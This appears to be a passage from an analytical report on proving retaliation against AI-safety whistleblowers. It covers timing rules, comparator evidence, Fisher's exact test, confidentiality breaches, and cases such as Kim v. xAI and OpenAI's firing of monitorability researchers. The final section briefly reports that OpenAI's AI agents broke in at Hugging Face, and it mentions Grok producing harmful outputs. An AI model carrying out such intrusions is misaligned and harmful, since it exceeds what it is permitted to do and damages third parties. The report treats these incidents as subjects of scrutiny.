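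*Protected employee conduct* (2023), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, gives the example of a worker "caught stealing" the day after exercising a protected right. The presumption would apply, but the employer could easily refute it with evidence of the theft. Once an employer produces evidence of a legitimate reason, the worker must show that this reason is a pretext. The committee noted that a court may infer pretext from the timing, who made the decision and the employee's earlier performance. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel interprets the enacted law the same way in *Navigating California's New Rebuttable Presumption Law*.

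On this reading, the presumption helps employees only with the first step. The bill's author had described a stronger rule that would shift the burden of proof to the employer, and pointed out that just over 90 per cent of retaliation claims filed with the state's Labor Commissioner were dismissed. The statute does not specify which version is right, or whether the presumption could establish that a disclosure was a contributing factor, which would leave the company to prove the same-decision defence.

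Employers' groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts already considered timing. They added that even a gap of less than 90 days may mean little if the employee received a raise or promotion in between. Robert Gruendel's raise undermines Figure AI's claim that he performed poorly, but it could also help the company, because it suggests that his earlier warnings had not turned managers against him.

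The evaluator was dismissed seven weeks after her message, well within the 90 days. If the message reported a violation, the presumption would apply, but the company would cite her late reports and she would still have to prove that this reason was a pretext.

### When concerns are frequent

If an employee raises one concern a year, about a quarter of randomly timed dismissals would fall within 90 days after a concern, because 90 days is about a quarter of a year. If she raises one every two months, every dismissal would fall within 90 days after a concern, whatever the reason for it, so the interval can't help distinguish retaliation from legitimate dismissal.

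The table shows the most that being dismissed within 90 days of raising a concern could add to the employee's case. The assumptions are that the chance of retaliation is one in five based on the other evidence, that concerns are evenly spaced, and that every retaliatory dismissal comes within those 90 days.

| Time between concerns | Unrelated dismissals within 90 days of a concern | Chance of retaliation after counting the interval |
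|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 50% |
| Six months | 49% | 34% |
| Four months | 74% | 25% |
| Two months | 100% | 20% |

Timing is therefore good evidence of retaliation when an engineer has objected once in her career, but poor evidence when a safety evaluator reports problems all the time. In California, the 90-day presumption could apply to almost any dismissal from a team that regularly reports violations.

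A very short interval between a concern and a dismissal is still some evidence of retaliation. If an employee raises a concern every two months, only about 5 per cent of randomly timed dismissals would fall within three days after one. Counting only the concerns that could have provoked the manager makes the timing more informative. A first message to the board is more likely to have done so than the twelfth monthly test report.

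### Sequences that remain informative

For employees who raise concerns often, the order of events can be more useful than the number of days. Three sequences stand out:

- The employee receives her first negative review soon after a concern. This is a change in how the company treats her, which needs an explanation. A new manager or a real decline in her work might supply one. If the bad review came first, she may have raised the concern to protect herself, as Justice Kennedy feared in *Nassar*.
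- The company departs from its normal review calendar. If it assesses everyone in February and August, it should be able to say why it assessed one dissenter in May.
- The company dismisses her just before a scheduled escalation, such as a presentation to the board. The manager then had a reason to act by a particular date. This is strong evidence only if the manager knew about the meeting and the dismissal could have stopped it or weakened its message.

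### Launches and share offerings

A launch can lead to both a safety concern and a dismissal without the concern causing the dismissal. The final tests give evaluators new results to object to, and the deadline makes arguments more heated. After the release, the company may reorganise the teams that worked on it. A funding round or share offering can have similar effects, because executives prepare for investors by looking for problems and cutting costs.

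These events also give a company more reason to retaliate, because an objection harms it most when the release date is fixed or investors are about to commit money. A launch close to the dismissal therefore doesn't by itself rule out retaliation.

### *Kim v. xAI*

Devin Kim, an engineer, joined Elon Musk's company xAI in April 2024. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, set out his account in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed in a California state court. Kim says that from December 2024 he complained to his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, and to others that the company was neglecting safety. He says he warned that its chatbot, Grok, might help people make bombs or biological weapons, and later that it discriminated between racial groups. According to Kim, Ba replied that "AI safety is useless".

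Kim moved to the safety team full-time in July 2025, after Grok had publicly praised Hitler. In August he sent the legal department a report on the model's bias, and Ba received a copy. On Friday 12 September he updated Musk on the project. Kim and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, planned to give company leaders a demonstration in or around the following week. On Monday 15 September, Kim says, Ba told him that the project was "not working out" and fired him.

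The 90-day interval is of little use here, because Kim describes raising safety issues every month from June to September. Even the fact that his dismissal came three days after his update to Musk is only moderately striking, because if he raised a concern once a month, about one in ten randomly timed dismissals would come that soon after one.

The planned demonstration is better evidence. If Ba knew about it and wanted to prevent it, that would explain why he acted on that Monday. But Kim does not say in the complaint how Ba learned of the plan. Musk had already heard the findings, and Hendrycks could have presented them without Kim, so firing Kim would not have kept the findings from the company's leaders.

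The date has other possible explanations. Kim says that at the Friday meeting Musk questioned whether Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models. If Ba heard about that, he may have been embarrassed. Kim also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting, which would be a motive unrelated to safety.

xAI was cutting staff at the time as well. On the same Friday it laid off at least 500 of the workers who label training data for Grok, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). On the Monday it told the remaining annotators that the layoffs were over and then dismissed more people, as Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month* reports. Kim had built the platform these workers used. But he had since moved to the safety team, neither report connects him with the layoffs, and the reason he says Ba gave was not restructuring.

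Kim sued on 9 June 2026, almost nine months after the firing and three days before the planned share offering of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX acquired xAI only in February 2026, so the offering does not help explain why xAI fired him in September 2025, though it might explain when he chose to sue.

Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). No ruling on Kim's claims has been reported. He relies on section 98.6, so the 90-day presumption could help him if he was reporting suspected violations of law when he complained about Grok. He could not use SB 53 because it took effect after he was fired.

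### *Baig v. Meta*

Attaullah Baig's case against Meta is about WhatsApp's security, not AI, but he documented when he told senior people about his concerns. Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* (2025) reproduces his complaint. He alleges that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data, and that he raised security problems with a manager about five times in the year to September 2022. That month he set them out in a document for senior executives.

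On 26 September, Baig says, the manager called the document "the worst doc I have seen in my life". Three days later his direct supervisor, who had praised his work in June, gave him negative feedback for the first time. A change like this can be evidence of retaliation even when an employee raises concerns often. However, the supervisor criticised the quality of his written work, and anyone who thought the document was badly written would probably also have said so within days of reading it.

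The later dates are these:

| Date | Event, according to Baig | Days before notice of dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2024 | First "Below Expectations" rating | 186 |
| 27 November 2024 | Complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets | 75 |
| 4 December 2024 | Letter telling Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the SEC complaint | 68 |
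| 17 January 2025 | Retaliation complaint to OSHA | 24 |
| 10 February 2025 | Notice of dismissal for poor performance | 0 |

Baig had complained inside the company for years, but reports to regulators were new. The short intervals after those reports are therefore stronger evidence of retaliation than a short interval after another internal warning would be. The letter to Zuckerberg is also evidence that Meta knew of the SEC complaint.

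Meta's best argument about timing is that the poor rating came more than three months before the SEC complaint. Like the school district in *Breeden*, it could say that it was already moving towards its decision before the complaint. Baig says that the rating relied on earlier retaliatory feedback, which would move the start of the dispute back to 2022. The date of the notice is weak evidence of motive, because Meta dismissed him in a wider round of performance-based layoffs. It would be more useful to know when managers put him on the layoff list, and whether they had heard about the SEC complaint by then.

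WhatsApp's head of communications, Carl Woog, said Baig had been dismissed for poor performance and was making "distorted claims", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). Another spokesperson disputed Baig's claim to have been head of security and said the Department of Labor had dismissed his complaint. Baig says the department had made no final decision after 180 days, which allowed him to go to court.

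Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed his lawsuit in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). She found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of SEC rules, securities fraud or wire fraud, so Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect what he had said. The dismissal was without prejudice, so he could try again. Like Wirth's, his case failed over what he had reported, and the court did not have to decide what the dates showed.

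## Comparing dissenters with other employees

Suspicious timing does not show what a company would have done if the employee had kept quiet. To help answer that, a court can compare the employee's treatment with that of a comparator, a colleague in a similar position who raised no concern. If the evaluator's manager dismissed her over three late reports but kept a comparator who had delivered five late, lateness alone does not explain the dismissal.

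An employer can always find some difference between two people. American courts disagree about how big a difference must be to rule out a comparator.

### How close the match must be

Jacqueline Lewis, a Black detective in Union City, Georgia, had a small heart attack in 2009. The next year her police chief required every officer to carry a Taser and to take a five-second shock in training. Her doctor advised against the shock. The department put her on leave and dismissed her 21 days later for being absent without permission. She sued for race and sex discrimination and named two white male officers as comparators. They had failed fitness tests in 2013 and 2014, and the department gave each 90 days' leave to get fit. One passed and returned to work. The department dismissed the other after 449 days on leave.

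In the Eleventh Circuit's *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), nine of the twelve judges held that neither man was a valid comparator. They required a claimant and her comparator to be "similarly situated in all material respects", which ordinarily means that the comparator:

- engaged in the same basic conduct or misconduct;
- was subject to the same policy or rule;
- had the same supervisor, although the judges allowed exceptions;
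- had a similar employment or disciplinary history.

The two men had gone on leave under a fitness policy that did not exist when Lewis lost her job. Training might fix their problems with balance and agility, but her doctor described her heart condition as chronic. Judge Rosenbaum, dissenting, accepted the wording of the test but accused the majority of refusing to compare officers whose situations were very similar. The city had judged all three officers physically unfit for patrol and put all three on leave.

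The Seventh Circuit had been more flexible in a case about threats at work. Denise Coleman, a Black clerk with 32 years at the US Postal Service, complained in 2005 that her managers were discriminating against her. That summer she went into hospital with depression and told her psychiatrist that she had thoughts of killing her supervisor. The psychiatrist warned the supervisor, and the Postal Service dismissed her under its rule against violence and threats. According to her evidence, two white mechanics had recently held a knife to a Black colleague's throat. The manager who approved her dismissal had treated that as "horseplay" and suspended them for a week.

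In *Coleman v. Donahoe* (2012), the Seventh Circuit revived the discrimination and retaliation claims of a clerk who compared her punishment with those of two mechanics. The trial judge had rejected the comparison because the mechanics had a different job and a different direct supervisor. The appeals judges looked for enough common features to allow "a meaningful comparison". They noted that the same manager had decided all three punishments and that the same rule applied to clerks and mechanics. They added that a difference between two employees is irrelevant if the employer never considered it when deciding what to do.

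The Seventh Circuit also used the phrase "in all material respects", so the two courts disagree mainly about which differences are material and how readily a judge may end a case because of them. The *Lewis* majority thought that a loose match could not rule out ordinary reasons for treating two people differently, and that Coleman's test would send nearly every case to trial. The *Coleman* judges feared that requiring near-identical comparators would defeat employees with good claims. The stricter wording matters more for AI companies because the Eleventh Circuit listed the courts covering New York and California among those that already used some version of it.

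Robert Whitmore's case shows how a court can use an imperfect comparator. Whitmore, an OSHA official, had criticised the agency in public and before Congress. The Labor Department removed him after altercations with another manager, Dubois, in which Whitmore threatened violence. Dubois had yelled, spat and been openly hostile, but faced no discipline. The judge who first heard the case refused to compare the two men because Whitmore had started the conflict and made the threat.

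In *Whitmore v. Labor* (2012), the Federal Circuit said that this approach was too narrow. Whitmore's threat made his conduct worse than Dubois's, but the judge should still have compared the two and allowed for the difference. The ruling also warned agencies against withholding evidence about comparators. The court also wanted the judge to consider whether Whitmore would have behaved as he did if his managers had not first made his workplace hostile. Otherwise an agency could provoke a whistleblower until he lost his temper and then dismiss him for it.

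This is the best approach for an AI company, where exact matches will be rare, because giving an imperfect comparator less weight keeps information that excluding it would lose. The *Lewis* majority's warning still applies, though. A comparator whose role, manager and applicable rule all differ from the evaluator's provides almost no evidence about why the company dismissed her.

### Claims without a close match

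An employee claiming retaliation does not need a comparator to make her first showing under *McDonnell Douglas*, because she can establish the causal link in other ways. She may still need one later to prove pretext. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) recounted that comparator evidence had been the only viable pretext argument left to Johnson, a retaliation claimant, and that it had sent his case back to the trial court after *Lewis* changed the standard.

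A claimant can also rely on all her evidence taken together, which American judges call a "convincing mosaic". Lewis did so five months after losing the argument about comparators, when a divided Eleventh Circuit panel let a jury hear her claims in *Jacqueline Lewis v. City of Union City, Georgia* (2019). The department had told her to stay away until her doctor cleared her, and then dismissed her for being absent. It accused her of not filing medical paperwork, but had set no deadline for it. The judges also considered how the department had treated the two white officers, even though neither was a valid comparator.

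In *Jenkins v. Nell* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit let another race-discrimination claimant reach a jury this way after the claim failed under *McDonnell Douglas*. The court has since explained that both approaches are ways to meet the same standard, which requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the employer broke the law.

A recent retaliation case involved Ahmed Ismael, a deputy sheriff in Georgia who was born in Iraq. In September 2021, he complained that a lieutenant had called him a terrorist. Eight days later, the sheriff dismissed him for driving his patrol car to another county to ask about a job and then to attend an interview. The comparators were former colleagues, who swore that they had often used patrol cars to collect food or children or to go to the gym, and that supervisors knew and never punished them. The sheriff testified that he had disciplined others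 for similar conduct, but could not find a record of it.

In *Ismael v. Roundtree* (2025), the trial judge dismissed evidence about how Ismael's colleagues were treated because they were not proper comparators. The Eleventh Circuit told the trial court to consider that evidence alongside the rest. The other evidence included an investigator's email telling another county that Ismael's disciplinary record was fine "thus far", and a dismissal report that managers had prepared before they interviewed him. A colonel also said an anonymous caller had reported the first trip, but his phone records showed no such call.

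Weighing all the evidence together keeps a good case from failing because one kind of evidence is missing. But it can also make several effects of one innocent cause look like separate evidence of retaliation. If the evaluator's manager handles every dismissal carelessly, that could explain the vague letter, the thin file and the failure to interview her. An investigator should check whether the manager's other dismissals show the same problems before counting all three against the company.

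### What to match at an AI company

Six characteristics matter most:

| Characteristic | Why it matters | A poor comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Standards of good work differ between jobs | An evaluator with late reports and a salesperson with missed targets |
| Access level | Mistakes by people with access to model weights or dangerous test results can do more harm | Two people who lost laptops, only one of which held unreleased results |
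| Rule broken | A company may reasonably enforce some rules more strictly | A leak and a shouting match |
| Seriousness | The same rule can cover trivial and grave breaches | A remark to a spouse and a full report sent to a rival |
| Prior record | Companies usually punish repeated breaches more severely | A first offence and a third |
| Decider | Managers differ in how strict they are | Two similar breaches handled by unconnected managers |

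How much each similarity between the dissenter and a coworker matters depends on the company's stated reason for the dismissal. The Seventh Circuit distinguished misconduct from poor performance. A rule against threats applies to everyone, so a clerk and a mechanic who break it are comparable. Standards for work quality depend on the job, so an employee dismissed for poor work needs to be compared with someone in a similar role.

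The evaluator's late reports are a performance issue, so her best comparator would be another evaluator under the same manager who was late just as often, had no worse a record and raised no concerns about the launch. If her manager instead accused her of sending restricted results to an outside server, a good comparator could be an infrastructure engineer who did the same, provided the files were about as sensitive and the same executive approved both punishments. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers for a "breach of trust". The most useful comparators for them would be colleagues who had mishandled similar information.

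How the company discovered each breach also matters. A company could punish every leaker it caught equally but search only the dissenters' files. The comparison would then show equal punishment because it would miss employees who had leaked just as much but raised no concerns. An investigator should therefore compare who was searched, and why, as well as who was punished.

### When the team is too small

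Suppose eight people evaluate models for dangerous behaviour, and five of them signed the objection to the launch. That leaves three possible comparators, and perhaps none of them has ever delivered a report late. If all eight had signed, there would be no comparators.

The company might point out that it kept the other four signatories. That is fair evidence that signing was not enough to get someone dismissed. It is weaker evidence that the person who wrote the objection was not dismissed for it, because a manager who wants to silence a team may only need to dismiss its most outspoken member.

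Three substitutes can help:

- **The same rule across teams.** If the company cites a security rule that applies to everyone, an investigator can look for breaches throughout the company. Teams that handle dangerous results may have good reason to be stricter, so the comparison works best between people with similar access.
- **The same manager's past decisions.** A manager who has always tolerated late work needs to explain why this employee's lateness was different. A new manager may have no history to examine, and an experienced one may have become stricter with everybody.
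- **The employee's own earlier reviews.** Comparing an employee with her earlier self keeps her role and abilities roughly constant. In Whitmore's case, the Federal Circuit found it significant that his reviews had worsened alongside his disclosures after decades of exceptional service. An employee's work can genuinely decline, however, and someone who has objected since her first month has no earlier period to compare.

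When none of these produces a match, which side is hurt depends on who has the burden of proof. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, the employee loses a way to show pretext. When the employer must prove the same-decision defence, the lack of a match can hurt the employer. The Federal Circuit said that an agency with no evidence about comparable employees might fail to prove its case. But the Federal Circuit (2025) also repeated that an agency does not need evidence on every *Carr* factor. A company with clear proof that an evaluator sold its secrets could therefore win even if no other employee had done so.

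### Counting dismissals across a company

A board or regulator with figures for the whole company can compare groups rather than individuals. Suppose that in one year an AI company dismisses 3 of the 12 employees who raised safety concerns and 20 of the 400 who did not. The dismissal rates are 25 per cent and 5 per cent. The gap is large, but it could be due to chance because only three of the dismissed employees had raised concerns.

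Fisher's exact test, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. The calculation has three steps:

1. Keep the totals fixed. There are 412 employees, of whom 12 are dissenters, and 23 dismissals.
2. Imagine that the company drew the 23 names from a hat. The probability that exactly *k* of them belong to dissenters is C(23, *k*) × C(389, 12 − *k*) ÷ C(412, 12), where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* people from *n*.
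3. Add the probabilities of every result at least as bad for dissenters as the real one, which here means three or more.

| Dissenters among the 23 names | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 49.7% |
| One | 36.3% |
| Two | 11.6% |
| Three or more | 2.4% |

The one-sided version of the test, which counts only outcomes in which dissenters fare badly, gives a result of about 0.02. Researchers often treat anything below 0.05 as unlikely to be due to chance.

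If the company had dismissed only two of the dissenters, the result would have been about 0.13, which few statisticians would find remarkable. One manager's decision about one person therefore determines whether the company's figures look suspicious. An investigator who excludes one of the three dismissed dissenters because that person was caught stealing would also have to examine the 20 other dismissals equally carefully and exclude the well-founded ones.

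A result of 0.02 means that a company whose dismissals had nothing to do with dissent would produce figures this lopsided about once in 40 years. People often misread it as a 2 per cent chance that the company is innocent. A regulator that ran the test on 40 innocent companies of this size should expect about one to look this bad.

A high figure does not rule out retaliation either. If a company dismissed one of 12 dissenters every year purely as punishment, the figure for each year would be about 0.47. Combining several years of data helps. If the company dismissed 2 of 12 dissenters and 20 of 400 others in each of three years, with different people each year, the combined figure would be about 0.01.

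Even a strong pattern does not identify which dismissals were retaliatory. If the company had chosen employees at random, it would have dismissed 0.7 dissenters on average. If it dismissed three, one of them may well have lost her job for a reason unrelated to her dissent. The figures justify reading all three files, but they are not enough to find against the manager in any one case.

### Who gets into the count

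Fisher's test accounts only for chance. It assumes that dissenters were otherwise as likely as their colleagues to lose their jobs, which may not be true at an AI company.

Dissenters may work in a team that the company was cutting anyway. Suppose 10 of the 12 dissenters belonged to an evaluation team of 40, and the company dismissed 3 of those 10 (30 per cent) and 7 of the team's other 30 members (23 per cent). Within the team, the test's p-value rises to 0.49. Nearly all of the gap between dissenters and other employees came from the cuts to that team, although someone would still have to ask why the company made them.

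Seniority can distort the count in either direction. Senior researchers may object more because they can easily find another job, and they may be harder to dismiss. Conduct can also distort it, because people who are blunt about safety may be blunt about everything. An employee who already expects to be dismissed may raise a concern to protect herself, so some dissenters will have been at risk before they objected.

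The result can also change depending on who counts as a dissenter. If the company counts only people who used a formal channel, it will miss those who complained in a meeting and kept their jobs. Adding four such people would raise the result from 0.02 to about 0.05. An investigator should choose the definition before seeing who was dismissed.

Dismissal counts leave out employees who resign. A manager can take away a dissenter's projects until she leaves, and the company will record a resignation. Suppose a company dismissed two of its 12 dissenters and pushed out a third. An investigator who counts the third must also count everyone else who was pushed out. If the company dismissed 20 of its 400 other employees and pushed out 10 more, the comparison is 3 of 12 against 30 of 400. If dissenters were no more likely than others to be dismissed or pushed out, the probability of three or more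 of them being among those 33 people would be about 0.06.

| Version of the count | Dissenters dismissed | Others dismissed | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 3 of 12 | 20 of 400 | 0.02 |
| One fewer dissenter dismissed | 2 of 12 | 20 of 400 | 0.13 |
| Four informal dissenters added | 3 of 16 | 20 of 396 | 0.05 |
| Two dismissals, with forced resignations added to both groups | 3 of 12 | 30 of 400 | 0.06 |
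| Evaluation team only | 3 of 10 | 7 of 30 | 0.49 |

Departures from safety work are common enough that how they are counted can affect a comparison of dissenters with other employees. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety with research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the latest of many safety exits and team closures. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reports that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over his role. A count of dismissals would wrongly omit a departure like this, but counting it as retaliation would also be wrong without evidence that he had objected to something and that the company pushed him out.

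Fear of retaliation can also skew the comparison by reducing the number of employees who dissent. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October said that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). If they are right, a company that retaliates may have few dissenters the following year and dismiss none of them, so its figures for that year would look good despite the earlier retaliation.

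### Layoffs and closed safety teams

A company's reason for laying off 40 people does not explain why it chose those 40. British law considers the choice separately. Under section 105 of the Employment Rights Act, dismissing someone in a genuine redundancy is automatically unfair if the employer chose her mainly because she made a protected disclosure and kept others in similar positions who were equally affected.

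Closing a whole team makes the comparison harder, because everyone on the team receives the same treatment. It also undermines Fisher's test, which treats each dismissal as a separate event. If three dissenters lose their jobs because an executive closed their team, the executive made only one decision, so the p-value of 0.02 greatly overstates the evidence.

Even the basic facts of a team's closure can be uncertain, as with OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining, ahead of a planned share offering. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological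 and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

OpenAI then denied the report. A spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that the leaders of research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different risks, but they disagree about whether this amounts to closing the team.

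Nobody seems to have been dismissed here, so there is no retaliatory dismissal to investigate. But an employer can still use a reorganisation to punish someone by taking away her authority or her access to models. Three kinds of evidence would help to distinguish such punishment from streamlining, and they apply equally to a closure in which people lose their jobs.

The comparison starts with the selection criteria. A company that planned to save money should be able to show how much it expected to save and which other teams it considered. Criteria that managers wrote before anyone proposed names are better evidence than scores they filled in afterwards. Some criteria also measure dissent indirectly. If managers score employees on "alignment with company priorities", an evaluator who tried to delay a launch will probably score badly, even if nobody mentions her objection. When Meta dismissed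 Attaullah Baig in a round of performance-based layoffs, the useful test would have been whether it kept any engineers with the same rating.

Reassignment offers show whom the company wanted to keep. Union City offered one of the officers in *Lewis* a job as a dispatcher, which did not require the fitness test, and kept it open for eleven months, but it offered Lewis nothing. The Eleventh Circuit said that a jury could consider this as evidence of unequal treatment, even if her condition was permanent. If an AI company closes a team of eight and finds new jobs for seven, it should be able to explain why it found none for the one who had objected. Her skills may have been too specialised, but the company should have looked for a vacancy before concluding that. At OpenAI, everyone apparently kept a job, which is evidence against a plan to get rid of dissenters. That evidence would be weaker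 if the dissenters received worse jobs than the others.

An investigator can test whether the work disappeared by checking whether the company hired replacements. In *McDonnell Douglas*, Green's initial case included showing that the company kept looking for mechanics after rejecting him. If an AI company closes its evaluation team to save money and advertises for evaluators two months later, it needs to explain why. The advertisement may use a different title, so an investigator should compare the duties. A company might also give the work to existing staff, as OpenAI reportedly did, either to streamline or to have the same tests run by people less likely to object. To tell which, an investigator would need to know who had objected before the change and what authority each objector had afterwards.

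## Dismissal for breaking a confidentiality rule

Comparing the evaluator with her colleagues is harder when her warning and the alleged misconduct are the same act than when the company accuses her of something unrelated, such as late work. Suppose her manager ignored her message, so she emailed it to a researcher at an outside safety organisation and attached the unfinished test results. The company dismisses her for leaking and says it would have dismissed anyone who sent those results outside. That may be true, and she may also be right when she says that nobody could have assessed her warning without the results.

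### Separating a warning from how the employee gave it

British tribunals allow an employer to argue that it objected to a separable feature of a complaint and not to the complaint itself. The leading case, *Martin v Devonshires Solicitors* (2010), concerned discrimination law. Martin, who worked for a law firm, made false allegations against its partners, which she sincerely believed because she was mentally ill. The firm said it dismissed her because she could not accept that the events had never happened and would probably make similar accusations again. The Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed that this was the reason, and not the fact that she had complained.

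Mr Justice Underhill gave simpler examples, such as an employee who insists on making a complaint by ringing the managing director at home at three in the morning. He also recognised that employers could abuse the argument. People who complain often exaggerate or lose their tempers, and he said tribunals should treat an employer who objects to ordinary behaviour of that kind as objecting to the complaint. He said they should separate the behaviour from the complaint only in clear cases.

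The Court of Appeal weakened that safeguard in *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022). It held that a tribunal can separate an employee's conduct from her disclosure even if the conduct was not especially bad. The tribunal has to find out what motivated the managers. If the conduct was only mildly unreasonable, their explanation is harder to believe, but the tribunal can still accept it.

Courts can also separate a disclosure from how the employee got the information. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher who thought his school's new computer system was insecure broke into it to prove the point, then told the school what he had done. The school gave him a formal warning, and he resigned. The Court of Appeal held that the law protected what he told the school, but not the break-in. Similarly, an evaluator who guessed an executive's password to confirm that the company had skipped tests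 would not be protected for guessing the password, even if the law protected the report.

A confidentiality rule can give an employer an easy excuse for retaliation. Nearly everything an AI company knows about an unreleased model is confidential, and a warning that contains no confidential facts is often too vague to act on or to count as a protected disclosure. A company that forbids sharing "any non-public information" can therefore find a breach in almost any useful warning to an outsider.

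One test of the company's stated reason is whether it would have dismissed an engineer who sent the same file to the same researcher to boast about good results. If not, the company's real objection was probably to the warning. Another test is how managers reacted when the evaluator first raised the concern internally, without attaching any files. If they were already trying to get rid of her before the breach, it may only have given them a reason they could state openly.

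### Taking documents

American courts usually weigh several factors when an employee takes or shares documents to support a claim against her employer. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), Kathleen Niswander, a claims adjuster, had joined a lawsuit accusing the company of paying women less than men. When her lawyers asked for relevant documents, she sent them claim files containing policyholders' private information. The files had nothing to do with pay, but she thought they would remind her of times the company had retaliated against her. The company dismissed her for breaking its privacy policy.

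The Sixth Circuit considered six factors, which the table applies to her and to the evaluator.

| Factor | Niswander | The evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| How she got the documents | Through her normal work, which helped her | Also through her normal work |
| Who received them | Her own lawyers, which helped her | A researcher who may have no duty to keep them secret |
| How confidential and how relevant they were | Private, and irrelevant to equal pay | Confidential, but directly relevant to her warning |
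| Why she handed them over | To jog her memory | To get an expert to check her concern |
| What the privacy policy covered | Customers' information | Depends on the written rule |
| Whether she could have kept the evidence without a breach | She could have made notes about the incidents | She could have described the results, or gone to a regulator |

Niswander lost, mainly because the files were irrelevant and she had a harmless alternative. The evaluator's case is stronger on relevance but weaker on her choice of recipient. It would also depend on what was in the results, because a table of failure rates is much less dangerous to share than the prompts that got the model to help with a pathogen.

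In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a company could lawfully dismiss Joyce Quinlan for taking a confidential document, but not for her lawyers' use of it in her sex discrimination case against the company. Quinlan, a personnel executive, had given her lawyers a performance review of the man promoted over her. The company dismissed her after the lawyers used the review to question him. The court restored the jury's verdict in her favour.

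Federal law gives firmer protection to an employee who discloses trade secrets to the government. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A company that doesn't mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee it later sues over trade secrets.

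The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or safety organisations, reports of dangers that break no law, or unlawful access to the material. It also protects the employee from a trade-secret claim but not from dismissal. If the company dismissed the evaluator for confidentially sending test results to California's attorney general, she would need a whistleblower law such as section 1102.5 to challenge the dismissal.

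### Telling people outside the company and the government

The evaluator's outside researcher is neither an official nor her lawyer. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, discussed this kind of disclosure after the OpenAI dismissals in autumn 2026. Nolan reports him saying that California protects employees who report to the government or within the company, but not those who tell private outsiders or the press. Bullock knew of no law protecting disclosures to AI safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that a dismissal could be legal and still be wrong, and withheld judgement on OpenAI's until more facts emerged.

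European human rights law leaves more room for public disclosure. Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accountancy firm PwC, and gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly multinational companies' tax returns. PwC dismissed him, and a criminal court later fined him €1,000. In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by 12 votes to 5 that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. It considered:

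- whether he had another effective way to report the matter;
- whether the information was authentic;
- whether he acted in good faith;
- how much the public interest in the information outweighed the harm to PwC and others;
- how severe the punishment was.

The tax arrangements were lawful, so Halet had no crime to report. The court held that information can still be of public interest if it concerns a practice that is legal but open to serious criticism, or if it contributes to a debate about possible harm to the public, and much safety dissent does one or the other.

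However, the case was about a criminal fine, and the European Convention on Human Rights binds states, not private companies. An employee dismissed by an AI company in London or Paris could still ask a national court to take *Halet* into account, but one in San Francisco could not. Even in Europe, an employee would struggle to justify releasing details of a dangerous capability if a regulator could have examined them in private.

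### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang involves most of these problems. Korbak and Balesni were safety researchers, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. All three had worked on keeping models "monitorable", meaning people can read a model's written reasoning and notice when it plans something harmful.

The main events, all in 2026, were these:

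- In July, OpenAI revealed its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. It later gave two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, six days to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.
- On 1 September, the news site The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which was said to perform better but show less of its reasoning. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.
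- On 12 September, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access.
- During September, OpenAI's security staff called the three into meetings. They asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
- In the last days of September or on 1 October, OpenAI dismissed them. Free Press Journal gives 1 October, the day the *Journal* broke the news.
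- On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied publicly the next day.
- On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman and asked for answers by 13 November.

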